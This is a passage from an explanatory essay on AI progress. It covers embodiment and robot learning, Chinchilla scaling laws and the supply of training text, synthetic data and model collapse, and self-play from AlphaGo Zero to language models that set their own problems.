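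Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick came closer to testing Harnad's proposal in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). They gave models examples of what a word such as "left" means in a grid drawn with text characters, then tested them on related words such as "right". Smaller models did poorly, but the largest version of GPT-3 could often generalize from a few examples to words it had not been shown. This result fits the map analogy, but the test is weaker because the grid was itself text.

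These results show that text contains more about colour and space than the dictionary analogy implies. They don't settle whether a model understands "red" in Bender and Koller's sense, since that depends on how one defines understanding. The question matters less for current systems than for GPT-3, because many, including Kimi K2.5, also learn from images. In 2024, LeCun dismissed such additions as "hacks" because the models of the time had not learned intuitive physics from video.

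### From knowledge to skilled movement

A model can know about a world without being able to act in it. Google DeepMind built SIMA 2 (2025) from Gemini, a model trained on text and images. SIMA 2 sees a video game's screen and acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse. According to DeepMind's report, Gemini without further training completed only a small share of the tasks in these three-dimensional worlds. After training on recordings of people playing, followed by reinforcement learning, SIMA 2 performed nearly as well as human players in games it had trained on, and it could also follow instructions in some new ones. In a further experiment, one Gemini model proposed tasks and another scored SIMA 2's attempts, and SIMA 2 improved without more recordings of human play.

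The SIMA 2 report says that the model largely kept Gemini's ability to reason after being trained to act, but not that the training improved this ability. If understanding in general depended on having a body, one might expect learning to act to help with other intellectual tasks too. But SIMA 2 acts through a keyboard and mouse rather than a physical body, so this is weak evidence against the idea.

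Physical robots have a similar difficulty turning a purpose into movement. In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed nine leading robot models videos of people doing household and other tasks, then had the robot do the same tasks in a changed scene. The models' performance held up when the researchers moved the objects or replaced them with others of the same kind, but collapsed when the robot had to use an object with a different function, such as a tap to fill a cup when the teapot in the video was missing. On tasks outside their training, every model succeeded less than 13 percent of the time without examples. Ten paired demonstrations by a person and a robot then brought large gains.

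A chatbot could easily suggest the tap. Some of the nine models were built on language models, and for these the researchers replaced the video with a detailed written description that included its purpose. These models did worse than the models given the video. This suggests that the description left out something useful for movement, although the models also differed in other ways.

RL can improve a robot beyond what it learned from demonstrations. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained its model $\pi^*_{0.6}$ (2025) on demonstrations and then on the robot's own attempts, with occasional corrections from people. The company reported that this more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest jobs, such as making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. Wagenmaker and colleagues also found that RL improved robots that had already learned by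 imitation. In both cases, the robots first learned from human demonstrations, as the large laboratories' approach would predict.

In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) got robots to outperform human operators without RL. They chose three tasks in which skilled people controlling a robot remotely succeeded in at most one attempt out of ten: carrying a plate of eight round tomatoes without spilling any, passing a marker from one gripper to the other and standing it upright, and pouring wine.

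The researchers gave a coding agent (a language model that writes programs) a description of each task and the robot's control software. The agent wrote guardrails, programs that alter risky commands, for example by limiting how far the plate can tilt. After each round of attempts, it reviewed the recordings and revised its code. When nine of ten markers reached the upright position but fell as the gripper let go, it added a slow, controlled release. The success rate for collecting demonstrations rose to between 70 and 90 percent. Robots that imitated these demonstrations, with the guardrails still active, succeeded 70 percent of the time with the tomatoes and 60 percent with the marker and the wine.

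These results partly support both sides. The coding agent could anticipate physical mistakes from a written description. But its first guardrails were inadequate, and every attempt at the wine task failed in the first two rounds. The agent needed records of what had happened to correct its expectations, though it didn't need to have handled a bottle itself.

### What a body might be needed for

The evidence from robots is most relevant to physical skill. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), LeCun points out that no robot can yet do what a ten-year-old can, and that no car can drive itself everywhere. Text has not been enough for these tasks. A robot needs data about how its own movements affect things, but V-JEPA 2 suggests that it may need surprisingly little, at least for simple tasks, if it has already been trained on a lot of video.

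It is less clear whether understanding requires a body. Blind people's knowledge and the experiments with text-only models are evidence against the claim that someone must see colours or visit places to know how one colour or place relates to another. Learning through several senses may still make such knowledge more reliable. Researchers could test this by training two models on the same text, and one of them also on video, then comparing how well they predict unusual physical events, such as whether a bent fork will balance on the rim of a glass.

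Almost none of this evidence concerns superintelligence. A system could outperform large groups of experts at proving theorems, writing software and analysing contracts while being unable to load a dishwasher. LeCun says language models excel at predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, but he argues that most of the real world is less predictable. His case therefore matters most for work like engineering and medicine, where a plan can fail for reasons nobody wrote down. Even there, the system wouldn't need its own body, because it could have people or robots carry out physical experiments.

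LeCun's stronger prediction, that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, therefore rests mainly on his claim that they can't plan. Parts of that claim now look wrong. In 2022 he wrote that specifying a goal for such a model as it runs was "essentially impossible", but people now give coding agents goals in a sentence. In his 2026 conversation with Manyika, he says only that a "pure" language model doesn't search for a good answer, and that systems which generate many candidates and select the best are no longer pure. That is defensible, but the large laboratories don't rely on pure language models.

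## Whether human data and the gains from pretraining are running out

Silver and Sutton base their case for experience on the assumption that developers have nearly used up the human data that can still improve a strong model. Whether this is true depends on how much a model gains from additional text and how much text is left.

### What a model gains from more text

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted a scaling law to the final losses:

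$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

*L* is the average loss per token, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are constants chosen to fit the data.

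Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. For a given amount of compute, Hoffmann's team found that the loss is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this with Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times as large but was trained on about a quarter as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed the 20-token rule. Under this rule, a developer who doubles the text also doubles the model, so the training run needs four times the compute.

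The constants were less reliable than the rule. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, recovered 240 of the results from the coloured dots in a published chart. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the program that fitted the original constants had stopped too early. The table shows what each version of the formula predicts when a developer doubles the data from 15 to 30 trillion tokens without changing the model's size.

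| Fit | *E* | *B* | *b* | Data term at 15 trillion | Data term at 30 trillion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | 1.693 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.072 | 0.059 | 0.013 |
| Corrected (2024) | 1.817 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.007 |

A gain of 0.007 makes the correct token about 0.7 percent more probable on average, which makes the whole text of a 1,000-token article more than 1,000 times as probable. Doubling from 1.5 to 3 trillion tokens would have gained 0.016 on the corrected fit. The law therefore predicts shrinking gains, so they don't show that it has stopped working.

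These numbers are rough. Hoffmann's models trained on at most 500 billion tokens, and 15 trillion is 30 times that. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices in training and curve fitting can significantly change the conclusions. In most comparisons in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula extrapolated less accurately than a newer one.

### Why the floor is not a limit on ability

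In the kettle sentence, a model that perfectly matched people's habits still had an average loss of 0.80, because people continue the sentence with different words. *E* is the same quantity for a whole body of text, and it measures how unpredictable that text is. A collection of standard contracts would have a lower *E* than a collection of poems, but a model trained on the contracts wouldn't necessarily be more capable.

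The average also doesn't show which tokens account for the remaining loss. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the answer to a hard problem, and a model gives the right answer a probability of only 0.0001. Its loss on that token is 9.2, which adds 0.009 to the average. This model could be within 0.01 of *E* and still fail every hard problem. A further drop of 0.007 might mean that it had learned to solve most of them, or only that it had become slightly better at guessing which synonym a writer would use.

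Patel (2023) thought in *Will scaling work?* that a model whose loss fell to *E* could automate most cognitive work, including AI research. He doubted that developers could reach *E* without synthetic data. RL isn't bound by *E*, because it rewards results and can make a model better at a task while making it worse at predicting human text.

### How much text is left

The best-known estimate of the effective stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024, *Will we run out of data?*). The calculation starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages with some 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At 4 bytes per token, and after allowing for the uncertainty in each number, this comes to about 510 trillion tokens.

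They then reduced the total, because experiments with filtering suggested that only 10 to 40 percent of web text is good enough to use. They multiplied what was left by a factor of up to five, because a model can be trained on the same text several times. For example, one fifth of 510 trillion tokens, counted three times, is 306 trillion. The effective stock includes this repetition, and the amount of distinct, usable text is closer to 100 trillion tokens.

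The largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues extended this trend, allowing for limits on compute, and gave an 80 percent chance that models would use the full stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. The stock would run out sooner if developers "overtrain" by training a smaller model on more text than the 20-to-1 rule recommends. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the rule only minimises the loss for a fixed training budget, and a small model is cheaper to run. With five times the recommended tokens per parameter, the stock would last until 2027.

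The same team had forecast in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They moved the date because well-filtered web pages turned out to be as useful as books and papers, and because repeating text worked better than expected. But Elon Musk said in January 2025 that AI training had exhausted human knowledge in 2024, according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*. He gave no figures in the remarks it quotes.

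In later work, Epoch AI still warns about text but is less worried about data in general. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* also counts images, video and repeated use of the same data, and estimates that the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens will be available by 2030. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, concludes that human text might run out by 2030 but that data as a whole won't, mainly because models can generate data for training in reasoning.

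The training sets whose sizes have been published in 2026 are smaller than the trend implied. If training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, they would have reached about 58 trillion in 2026. DeepSeek used 33 trillion for its larger V4 model, and the K2 Team used 15.1 trillion. Closed laboratories may use more, but they don't publish their sizes. If growth has slowed everywhere, the stock of human text will last longer than forecast, although a shortage of good text may be one reason for the slowdown.

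In the long run, the supply of human text can't keep pace with demand from training. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, so under the 20-to-1 rule the amount of text needed doubles every year. Villalobos and colleagues think the indexed web grows by at most 10 percent a year. They calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and closed social platforms hold far more text than that, but using them would be a grave violation of privacy and would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

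Developers are already looking for training data beyond the web. *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a July 2026 article on the Chinese business site 钛媒体, reports that AI companies are buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million copies. At 100,000 words each, a million different books would hold about 125 billion tokens, less than one percent of a 15-trillion-token training set. The buyers presumably want the books for their quality or for knowledge that isn't online.

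The scaling law can also be used to roughly estimate how much the unused text would help. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the corrected fit predicts that an unlimited supply of similar text would lower the loss by only 0.032. Using the full stock of 300 trillion tokens would lower it by about 0.021, or two thirds of that amount.

### Making the same text go further

The cheapest response to a shortage is to train on the same text more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a large set of models with different amounts of repetition and extended the scaling law to cover it. If a model reads *U* distinct tokens once and then repeats them *R* times, the effective amount of data is

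$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

where the fitted constant $R^{*}$ is about 15. Four passes, meaning three repeats, are worth 3.7 passes' worth of new text, so little is lost. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5, and no number of passes can be worth more than 16. Muennighoff's team also found that adding computer code to a limited supply of text could double the data again.

Repetition eventually makes a model memorise its training text instead of learning general patterns. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examined how far a developer could get with a fixed amount of text and no limit on compute. The researchers limited memorisation through regularisation, constantly pulling the model's parameters towards zero, and the best setting was 30 times stronger than usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which works because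 the models make partly different errors. They predicted that the full method, trained on 200 million tokens of text, would match the standard method trained on about five times as much. A single smaller model trained to imitate the group kept most of the benefit.

This result shows that developers can train better models on the same data by using more compute, which they usually had no reason to do while text was plentiful. But 200 million tokens is only about 1/75,000 of a 15-trillion-token training set. The researchers' scaling laws predict that the advantage persists with more data, though nobody has published a test at the scale of a frontier model.

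Developers can also have a model rewrite each text in different ways. Moonshot AI tested this for Kimi K2 using short factual questions. A model trained ten times on the original text answered 23.8 percent correctly, while one trained once on each of ten rewrites answered 28.9 percent correctly. The rewrites added no facts, but their varied wording made the model less able to rely on memorising a particular sentence. This fits the finding by Abreu and colleagues that rewording helped a model combine facts from different experts. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) stresses that a rewrite has to stay faithful to its source, or the rewriting model's errors become training data.

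A developer can also train a larger model on the same text. According to Villalobos and colleagues, this could bring gains equivalent to another hundredfold increase in compute before progress levels off. Other researchers have responded to limited data by replacing next-token prediction. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes diffusion language models as one such response. These models learn to restore missing tokens anywhere in a passage, so the same passage can supply many different training examples.

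### Whether synthetic data ruins a model

Rewriting starts from human text. If models instead learn mainly from other models' output, rare things can disappear. Suppose one article in 100 mentions a certain disease. If a model imitates these articles perfectly and writes 100 of its own, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the disease. In that case, a second model trained only on those 100 articles would learn nothing about the disease, and neither would any model trained only on the second model's output.

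Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this effect, called model collapse, in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They trained a small language model on encyclopedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. After several generations, the models produced repetitive nonsense. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept 10 percent of the original articles in each round's training data.

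Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued the same year that the experiment's design caused the collapse. Each generation had thrown away most or all of the earlier data, whereas in practice the old web pages remain available when new ones appear. When they let real and synthetic data accumulate, the language models they tested didn't collapse. They also proved a result for linear regression, a simple method of fitting a line to data. If each generation replaces the data, the error after *n* generations is *n* times the error of the first. If the data accumulate, it is at most

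$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

times the first error. After 100 generations, replacement has multiplied the error by 100, while accumulation has raised it by less than two thirds.

Keeping the real data prevents the runaway decline, and developers have good reason to keep it. But the proof shows only that the models don't get much worse, not that each generation improves on the last. Improvement requires a way to separate good output from bad, such as a proof checker or a unit test. Villalobos and colleagues found that synthetic data had worked best where such checks exist, as in mathematics and programming, and were unsure whether this success would extend to ordinary language.

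Contamination of the web by AI-written text is a more practical worry. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) reports that Pew, an American research organisation, found signs of AI authorship in more than a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's release. Archives preserve older human text, but it is becoming harder to identify new human writing, including reports of recent events and discoveries.

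### What happened at the largest scale

At the end of 2023, Patel wrote a debate about data between a sceptic and a believer. The sceptic estimated that training a model to write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ operations. Under the 20-to-1 rule, that model would need almost 600 quadrillion tokens, about 2,000 times the stock that Villalobos and colleagues later estimated. The believer replied that RL would become practical once models solved hard tasks at least occasionally. Amodei had told Patel earlier that year that he didn't expect data to be the obstacle.

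Sutskever's view of the data supply was close to the sceptic's. In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, he said that pretraining as researchers knew it would end, because compute keeps growing while there is only one internet. He expected agents, synthetic data and more computation when models are used to take over. He was predicting the method's future, and offered no evidence that pretraining loss had stopped falling.

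Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. On AIME 2024, the mathematics contest that DeepSeek also used, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for GPT-4o. Larger-scale pretraining evidently helped, although the models also differed in other ways. But o3-mini, a much cheaper model that OpenAI had trained by RL to reason at length, scored 87.3 percent. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for programmers, which by then included a cheaper model that did similar work.

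Epoch AI then estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had used less training compute than GPT-4.5. By Epoch AI's account, OpenAI could improve a smaller model faster through post-training than by pretraining a bigger one. Epoch AI didn't expect this to last, because post-training would also come to need a lot of compute. But the early gains from RL took so little compute that, for a while, more pretraining looked like a poor use of it.

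Other laboratories said that pretraining was still improving their models. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind, credited its performance to improvements in both pretraining and post-training and saw "no walls in sight". Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic was still seeing gains from pretraining. Both companies need investors to believe this, and neither published loss curves that would let outsiders check it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also haven't published the training compute of their 2026 models, so outsiders can't tell how much recent progress came from larger pretraining runs.

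Of the things that might have slowed unexpectedly, the improvement in pretraining loss is the least likely to have done so. No public result shows a large model with a higher loss than a well-fitted scaling law predicted, though the companies that could report one have little incentive to. The return on money spent on pretraining did fall relative to reinforcement learning, as GPT-4.5 and o3-mini show. Each further gain from pretraining also gets more expensive, because doubling both the text and the model size takes four times the compute and lowers the loss by less than the previous doubling did.

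The clearest slowdown is in the supply of new human text, because compute grows several-fold a year while the web barely grows. Repeating text, rewriting it and regularising more heavily can postpone the effects, probably by several years. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *But won't we run out of data*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, arguing that a shortage will delay the laboratories only until someone invents more data-efficient methods, which must be possible because people learn from far less data. Human learning does show that such methods can exist, but we can't tell from it how long they will take to find.

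## What self-play has achieved without human data, and where it has failed

A system that learns by playing against itself doesn't run out of training data, and the data get better as it improves. Board games are the clearest example. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games in 2017.

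### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. Given a position on the board, the network outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 and 1, its estimate of who will win. Its parameters start out random, so at first it plays nonsense. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop with these steps:

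1. Before each move, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, each of which follows one line of play a little further. The network suggests which moves to explore and rates the positions they lead to.
2. The program favours the moves that the search explored most often, and plays for both sides until the game ends.
3. The rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's preferences and its values come closer to the actual result.
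5. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

In each simulation, the search picks the move *a* with the highest

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

where *Q* is the average value of the positions that *a* has led to so far, *P* is the network's probability for *a*, *N* counts how often the search has tried a move, and *c* is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network likes but the search has seldom tried.

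Suppose the network gives an attack a probability of 60 percent, a defence 30 percent and a quiet move 10 percent. After 100 simulations divided in those proportions, the second term is about 0.1 for all three moves if *c* is 1. If positions after the attack average −0.1 and positions after the quiet move average 0.4, the search now prefers the quiet move. It might end like this:

| Move | Network's probability | Simulations | New target for the network |
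|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 60% | 300 | 19% |
| Defence | 30% | 100 | 6% |
| Quiet move | 10% | 1,200 | 75% |

Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, the loss for this position is

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

where *z* is 1 if the player went on to win and −1 if not, *v* is the network's value, $\pi_a$ is the target for each move and $p_a$ is the network's probability. The second part is 1.90 here, and would drop to 0.70 if the network matched the search exactly. This is the same kind of loss as in pretraining, but the network imitates a stronger version of itself instead of a person.

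Each round produces better data because looking ahead corrects many of the network's mistakes, and the next search starts from those corrections. The final AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it simply played its network's most probable move. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

Game results also become more informative as the player improves. Suppose a player can win from some position only by finding ten correct moves in a row. A player who finds each one 70 percent of the time wins about 3 percent of such games, so the position wrongly appears lost. At 95 percent per move, the player wins 60 percent of them.

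The loop could still go wrong if a bad network generated the next games. Silver's team therefore made each new network play 400 games against the current best, and used it for self-play only if it won more than 55 percent. They also added random noise to the network's move probabilities so that the search would sometimes try moves the network had rated as unlikely.

### Playing better while predicting people worse

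After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. The two programs also had different networks, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of training without human data. In a separate experiment, two changes to the network's design each added around 600 rating points.

Silver and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training a network of the same design on human games. It predicted 54.3 percent of professional players' moves, compared with 49.0 percent for the self-taught network. The human-trained network also played better at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within 24 hours. A larger self-taught network, trained for 40 days, still predicted only 51.3 percent of the professionals' moves. The network that best predicted professionals was not the one that played best, so predicting people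 and playing well are different skills in Go.

But the network trained on human games did no self-play afterwards, so the experiment compares self-play with imitation alone. The large laboratories' approach is closer to that of AlphaGo Master, which started from human games and then learned with the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games, so starting from human games didn't limit it to human level. But it lost 89–11 to the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. The human games may have held it back, although Master also relied on hand-designed features.

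AlphaGo Zero rediscovered common opening sequences that people had worked out over centuries, then began to play previously unknown variations more often. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, long capturing sequences that can cross the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

DeepMind then removed most of what was specific to Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) used nearly identical settings to train AlphaZero on chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a program that relied on human chess knowledge, after four hours of training, though it had 5,000 specialised processors generating the games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported a fuller test in *AlphaZero*. The program won 155 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish,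 lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won 91.2 percent of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program can be both general and strong. But only the learning method was general. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network couldn't play Go.

### Why board games suit self-play

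Several features of these games made learning by self-play possible. The rules are exact, so the search can work out where any sequence of moves leads. The simulator takes almost no computing time to run, whereas people would need 560 years to play 4.9 million one-hour games one after another. Every game also has an unambiguous result, which requires no human labour to judge and can't be biased in the player's favour.

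The fourth condition, that two players have directly opposed interests, matters because such a game has a strategy that guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who picks each option at random a third of the time breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does. A program that finds such a strategy by playing itself can use it safely against people without knowing anything about them.

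Self-play can work even when the system's search isn't given the rules. MuZero learned its own model of them, though it still practised in a perfect simulator. Self-play can also work in games with chance and hidden information. Silver and Sutton list backgammon, poker and Stratego among its successes.

Even in Go, self-play doesn't find the unbeatable strategy that exists in theory. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a superhuman program that had learned mainly from self-play. The opponent won more than 97 percent of its games by luring KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing well in general. Human experts could learn the trick and use it. Such positions had apparently been rare in KataGo's training because neither side in self-play gained by creating them.

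### StarCraft and the problem of exploration

StarCraft II is a computer game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. It has exact rules, a simulator and a clear winner, but a player sees only part of the map and has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top league and outranked 99.8 percent of ranked human players. AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games.

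The researchers tested how much this mattered by training simplified versions. On their rating scale, a program that never acts scores 0, and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418.

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation without RL | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitator's play | 1,400 |
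| The same, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

Without human data, AlphaStar did worse than the "very easy" opponent. Vinyals and colleagues explain this with the example of a program that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft before it can use them, it loses more often, so reinforcement learning discourages it from building them. It would have to carry out thousands of correct steps by chance to discover that aircraft are worthwhile, whereas human games already contain examples of the strategy.

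Most of the benefit came from using human data throughout RL. Starting RL from the imitator and letting it change freely scored only 84 points more than imitation alone, while the methods in the last two rows added another 520. These experiments used one map, one match-up and a limited amount of training, so they don't prove that self-play from scratch could never work.

StarCraft strategies can also form a cycle in which each beats the next, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program that trains only against its latest version may keep cycling through them, forgetting how to beat older strategies. In the simplified experiments, a program trained by plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519 but won only 46 percent of games against the past version that beat it most often. Training against past versions as well, especially the difficult ones, raised that win rate to 71 percent. The full system used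 a league of almost 900 players, including some that trained solely to find weaknesses in the main ones.

OpenAI Five, a system for the team game Dota 2, learned without recordings of human play and beat a professional team. But its designers still guided its learning by writing rewards for intermediate achievements, and they simplified some of the game's rules.

### Diplomacy and human conventions

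Self-play can also fail when players need to cooperate. For example, an agent that learned to drive on roads containing only copies of itself would settle on keeping left or right by accident, since both work equally well. It might then drive flawlessly among its copies but dangerously in a country with the opposite rule. More self-play wouldn't help, because the agent's choice never causes problems among its copies.

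Diplomacy is a seven-player board game in which armies need one another's support, so a player without allies seldom gets far. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without human data. It became superhuman in a two-player variant, where the players' interests are opposed. In the seven-player game, its strategy was incompatible with that of agents whose training started from human games. The researchers concluded that self-play alone may not be enough for superhuman performance in Diplomacy.

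The following year, in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, much the same team kept self-play close to human habits. In its basic form, their method chooses action *a* with a probability proportional to

$$h(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

where *h* is the probability that a model of human players gives the action, *Q* is its expected score and $\lambda$ sets the pull towards human play. Suppose people support a neighbour 90 percent of the time and attack 10 percent, and that attacking has an expected score of 0.4 compared with 0.3 for support. With $\lambda$ at 1, the agent attacks 11 percent of the time, almost like a person. At 0.1 it attacks 23 percent of the time, and at 0.02 it attacks 94 percent.

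The researchers entered two versions of their agent, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Both had a higher average score than anyone else who played more than two games. Human data helped in a different way than in StarCraft, by showing the agent what other players would expect and how they would probably respond. A system that has to negotiate with people needs that information from somewhere, but one that designs batteries doesn't, because the way lithium behaves doesn't depend on human conventions.

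### Language models that set their own problems

Researchers have tried to recreate the conditions of a board game for language models. In *Absolute Zero: Reinforced Self-play Reasoning with Zero Data* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had one model invent small programming puzzles and solve them. Given a program, the model might have to work out the output for a particular input, or find an input that produces a particular output. In other puzzles, it had to write a program that fit several input-output examples. Running the code shows whether the answer is right.

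The model also earns a reward for proposing useful puzzles. If its average success rate on a puzzle is *s*, the reward is 1 − *s*, or zero if the model always or never solves the puzzle. A puzzle that it solves in two of eight attempts therefore earns 0.75. As the model improves, old puzzles become too easy to earn much, so it has to propose harder ones.

The method improved results on standard tests of programming and mathematics, even though the model had practised only on its own puzzles. But "zero data" describes only this stage, as with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because the models had already been pretrained on human text and code. Larger models gained more, with average scores across the tests rising by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and by 13.2 points for one with 14 billion.

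Another weakness of the proposer's reward is that a harder puzzle may just be more convoluted, because nothing in the reward makes it resemble a problem that anyone needs to solve. Chess doesn't have this weakness. The aim is to win at chess, so a stronger opponent always gives relevant practice.

The loop is less reliable without a program to check the answers. In *R-Zero* (2025), Huang and colleagues had one copy of a model set mathematics questions for another and treated the second copy's most common answer to each question as correct. This worked for a while, but as the questions became harder, the share of these answers that were right fell from 79 to 63 percent over three rounds, so the model was training on more of its own errors.

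Later work applied self-play to software repair and search. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (December 2025), Wei, Sun and colleagues had a model put bugs into real software and learn to repair them. The model did better than when it trained on problems described by people. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), Yue and colleagues extended the idea to questions that a model answers by searching for information. They report that it matched or beat search agents trained on human-written questions and answers. In both cases the practice problems were new, but people had written the software and the documents.

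Genewein and colleagues suggest that training on self-generated interaction data may overcome a shortage of human data "relatively smoothly". These experiments support that claim for tasks whose results are easy to check, provided the model starts with human data. They offer little evidence about work like running a company, where there's no simulator and the opponent doesn't improve in step with the learner.

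### Language and general knowledge

No published system has acquired a human language or broad knowledge of the world without human data. Meta's Cicero (2022), for example, which plays the version of Diplomacy with negotiation, learned to talk from human text and from messages people had sent in earlier games.

Agents can invent their own codes. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge "Naturally" in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017), two agents exchanged symbols so that one could learn the properties of an object only the other could see. They succeeded almost perfectly, but usually with codes that had little of the structure of human language. Even a much richer invented language wouldn't be English, because English is a convention, like driving on the left. An agent can learn it only from people or from something they have recorded.

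Much general knowledge also can't be learned through self-play. An agent could in principle discover gravity in a good enough simulator, but it could not work out who ruled France in 1700. DeepMind's AdA (2023) comes closest to general ability without human demonstrations. It practised on a vast range of generated three-dimensional tasks and could then adapt to unfamiliar ones about as quickly as people. It learned to experiment and use what it found, but only within a family of tasks its designers had defined, and it learned no facts about the world outside the simulation.

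### Learning how to learn

Experience can also improve the learning method itself. Researchers normally write the formula for updating an RL agent after a reward. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues used a neural network to produce these updates instead. Many agents learned to play games using the network's updates, and an outer training process adjusted the network so that agents using its updates would earn more reward. The network also determined what some of the agents' internal predictions were about, which researchers usually choose.

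A rule discovered this way on 57 Atari video games outperformed all existing rules on those games. It also outperformed several leading hand-designed methods on games that weren't used to discover it. This supports Sutton's view that learned methods eventually overtake designed ones, though people still designed the discovery process and much of the agent. The discovered rules improved when the researchers added more varied environments, so progress by this route still depends on having enough environments to train in.

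## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

AlphaZero started from random play, so everything it learned about chess came from RL. A language model begins RL with whatever pretraining taught it, which makes RL's contribution harder to identify. RL may teach the model to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may only make the model more consistent on problems it could already solve sometimes. If RL only improves consistency, the model's abilities remain limited by what it learned from human data.

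### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers usually study this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

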